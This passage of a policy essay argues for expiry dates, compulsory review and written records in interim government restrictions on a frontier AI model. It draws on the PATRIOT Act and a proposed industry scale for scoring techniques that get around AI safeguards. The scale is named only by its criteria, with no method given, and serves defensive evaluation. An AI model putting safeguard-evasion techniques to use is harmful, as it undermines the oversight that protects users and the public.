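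An expiry date ends an interim decision unless someone renews it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can act before they understand a risk well and decide again when they know more. Legislators also keep more control over the executive, which needs their approval to extend its powers. An official who restricts a new AI model faces a similar situation, but Gersen's case rests mostly on theory and history, not on measurements of how often expiry dates correct mistakes.

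Critics object that legislatures routinely renew temporary laws, and the history of the USA PATRIOT Act partly supports this objection. In 2001 Congress set 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

One of the other two was section 215, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed it several times. But in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program, the section came up for renewal again and Congress ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 it let the expanded power lapse. Because the power was set to expire, opponents only had to block a renewal rather than pass a repeal. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider a decision, but it makes it much more likely that critics can get them to.

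Renewal would be less automatic if the person seeking it had to publish new evidence and the law limited the number of renewals. Expiry dates suit restrictions best and are useless for published weights. An approval that expires could cut off hospitals and other customers overnight, so it needs a notice period.

**Compulsory review** would require the new body to reconsider each interim decision by a fixed date. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the Government Accountability Office found that when nine US agencies reviewed their existing rules, the reviews required by law usually led to no change, while those the agencies chose to do led to changes more often. This is partly because agencies choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, but the difference still suggests that a new AI board would treat a long list of compulsory reviews as paperwork, as some officials have treated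 ratification. A short list of the riskiest decisions would probably get more attention.

Any review depends on written reasons and preserved records. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, complains that the government justified the June controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. A board that wanted to reconsider those controls in 2027 would have little written evidence to review. The copyright royalty judges, by contrast, could decide their predecessors' case afresh because they had a full written record.

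For AI, officials should also make sure someone keeps the model, its safeguards, and the exact prompts testers used. Developers replace models quickly, and a board can't repeat a test on a model that no longer exists.

A narrow interim decision gives people less to rely on and leaves less to undo. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so the department could write a more targeted measure two weeks after the broad one. But organizations that get early access gain an advantage over others and may want to keep the list short.

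A shared way to judge how serious a weakness is could help officials choose a narrower measure at the start. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring techniques for getting around safeguards on four criteria:

- how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily people can find it

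If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique that led to the June controls would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The companies have an interest in a scale that makes most weaknesses look minor, so a government tester should score the weaknesses too.

All these remedies assume that officials can act cautiously now and correct themselves later. The strongest objection is that delay is also a decision, and some of the harm it causes is permanent. The OECD points out that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. Defenders as well as attackers can use Mythos to find software flaws. If officials keep it from a hospital's security team for two months, and an attacker finds a flaw in the hospital's systems first and steals records, restoring the team's access won't undo the theft.

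An option-value calculation accounts for this only if it uses a realistic figure for the loss from waiting. In the example, suppose that a six-month wait causes a loss of 3 and that the loss keeps growing at the same rate. Waiting for a perfect test is then better than publishing the weights only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. For the test that catches 80% of dangerous models, the limit is about ten months. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would not take effect for 18 months, and a president could keep a board empty for longer than that by nominating nobody. An official who decides to wait for a board should therefore set a date for deciding without it.
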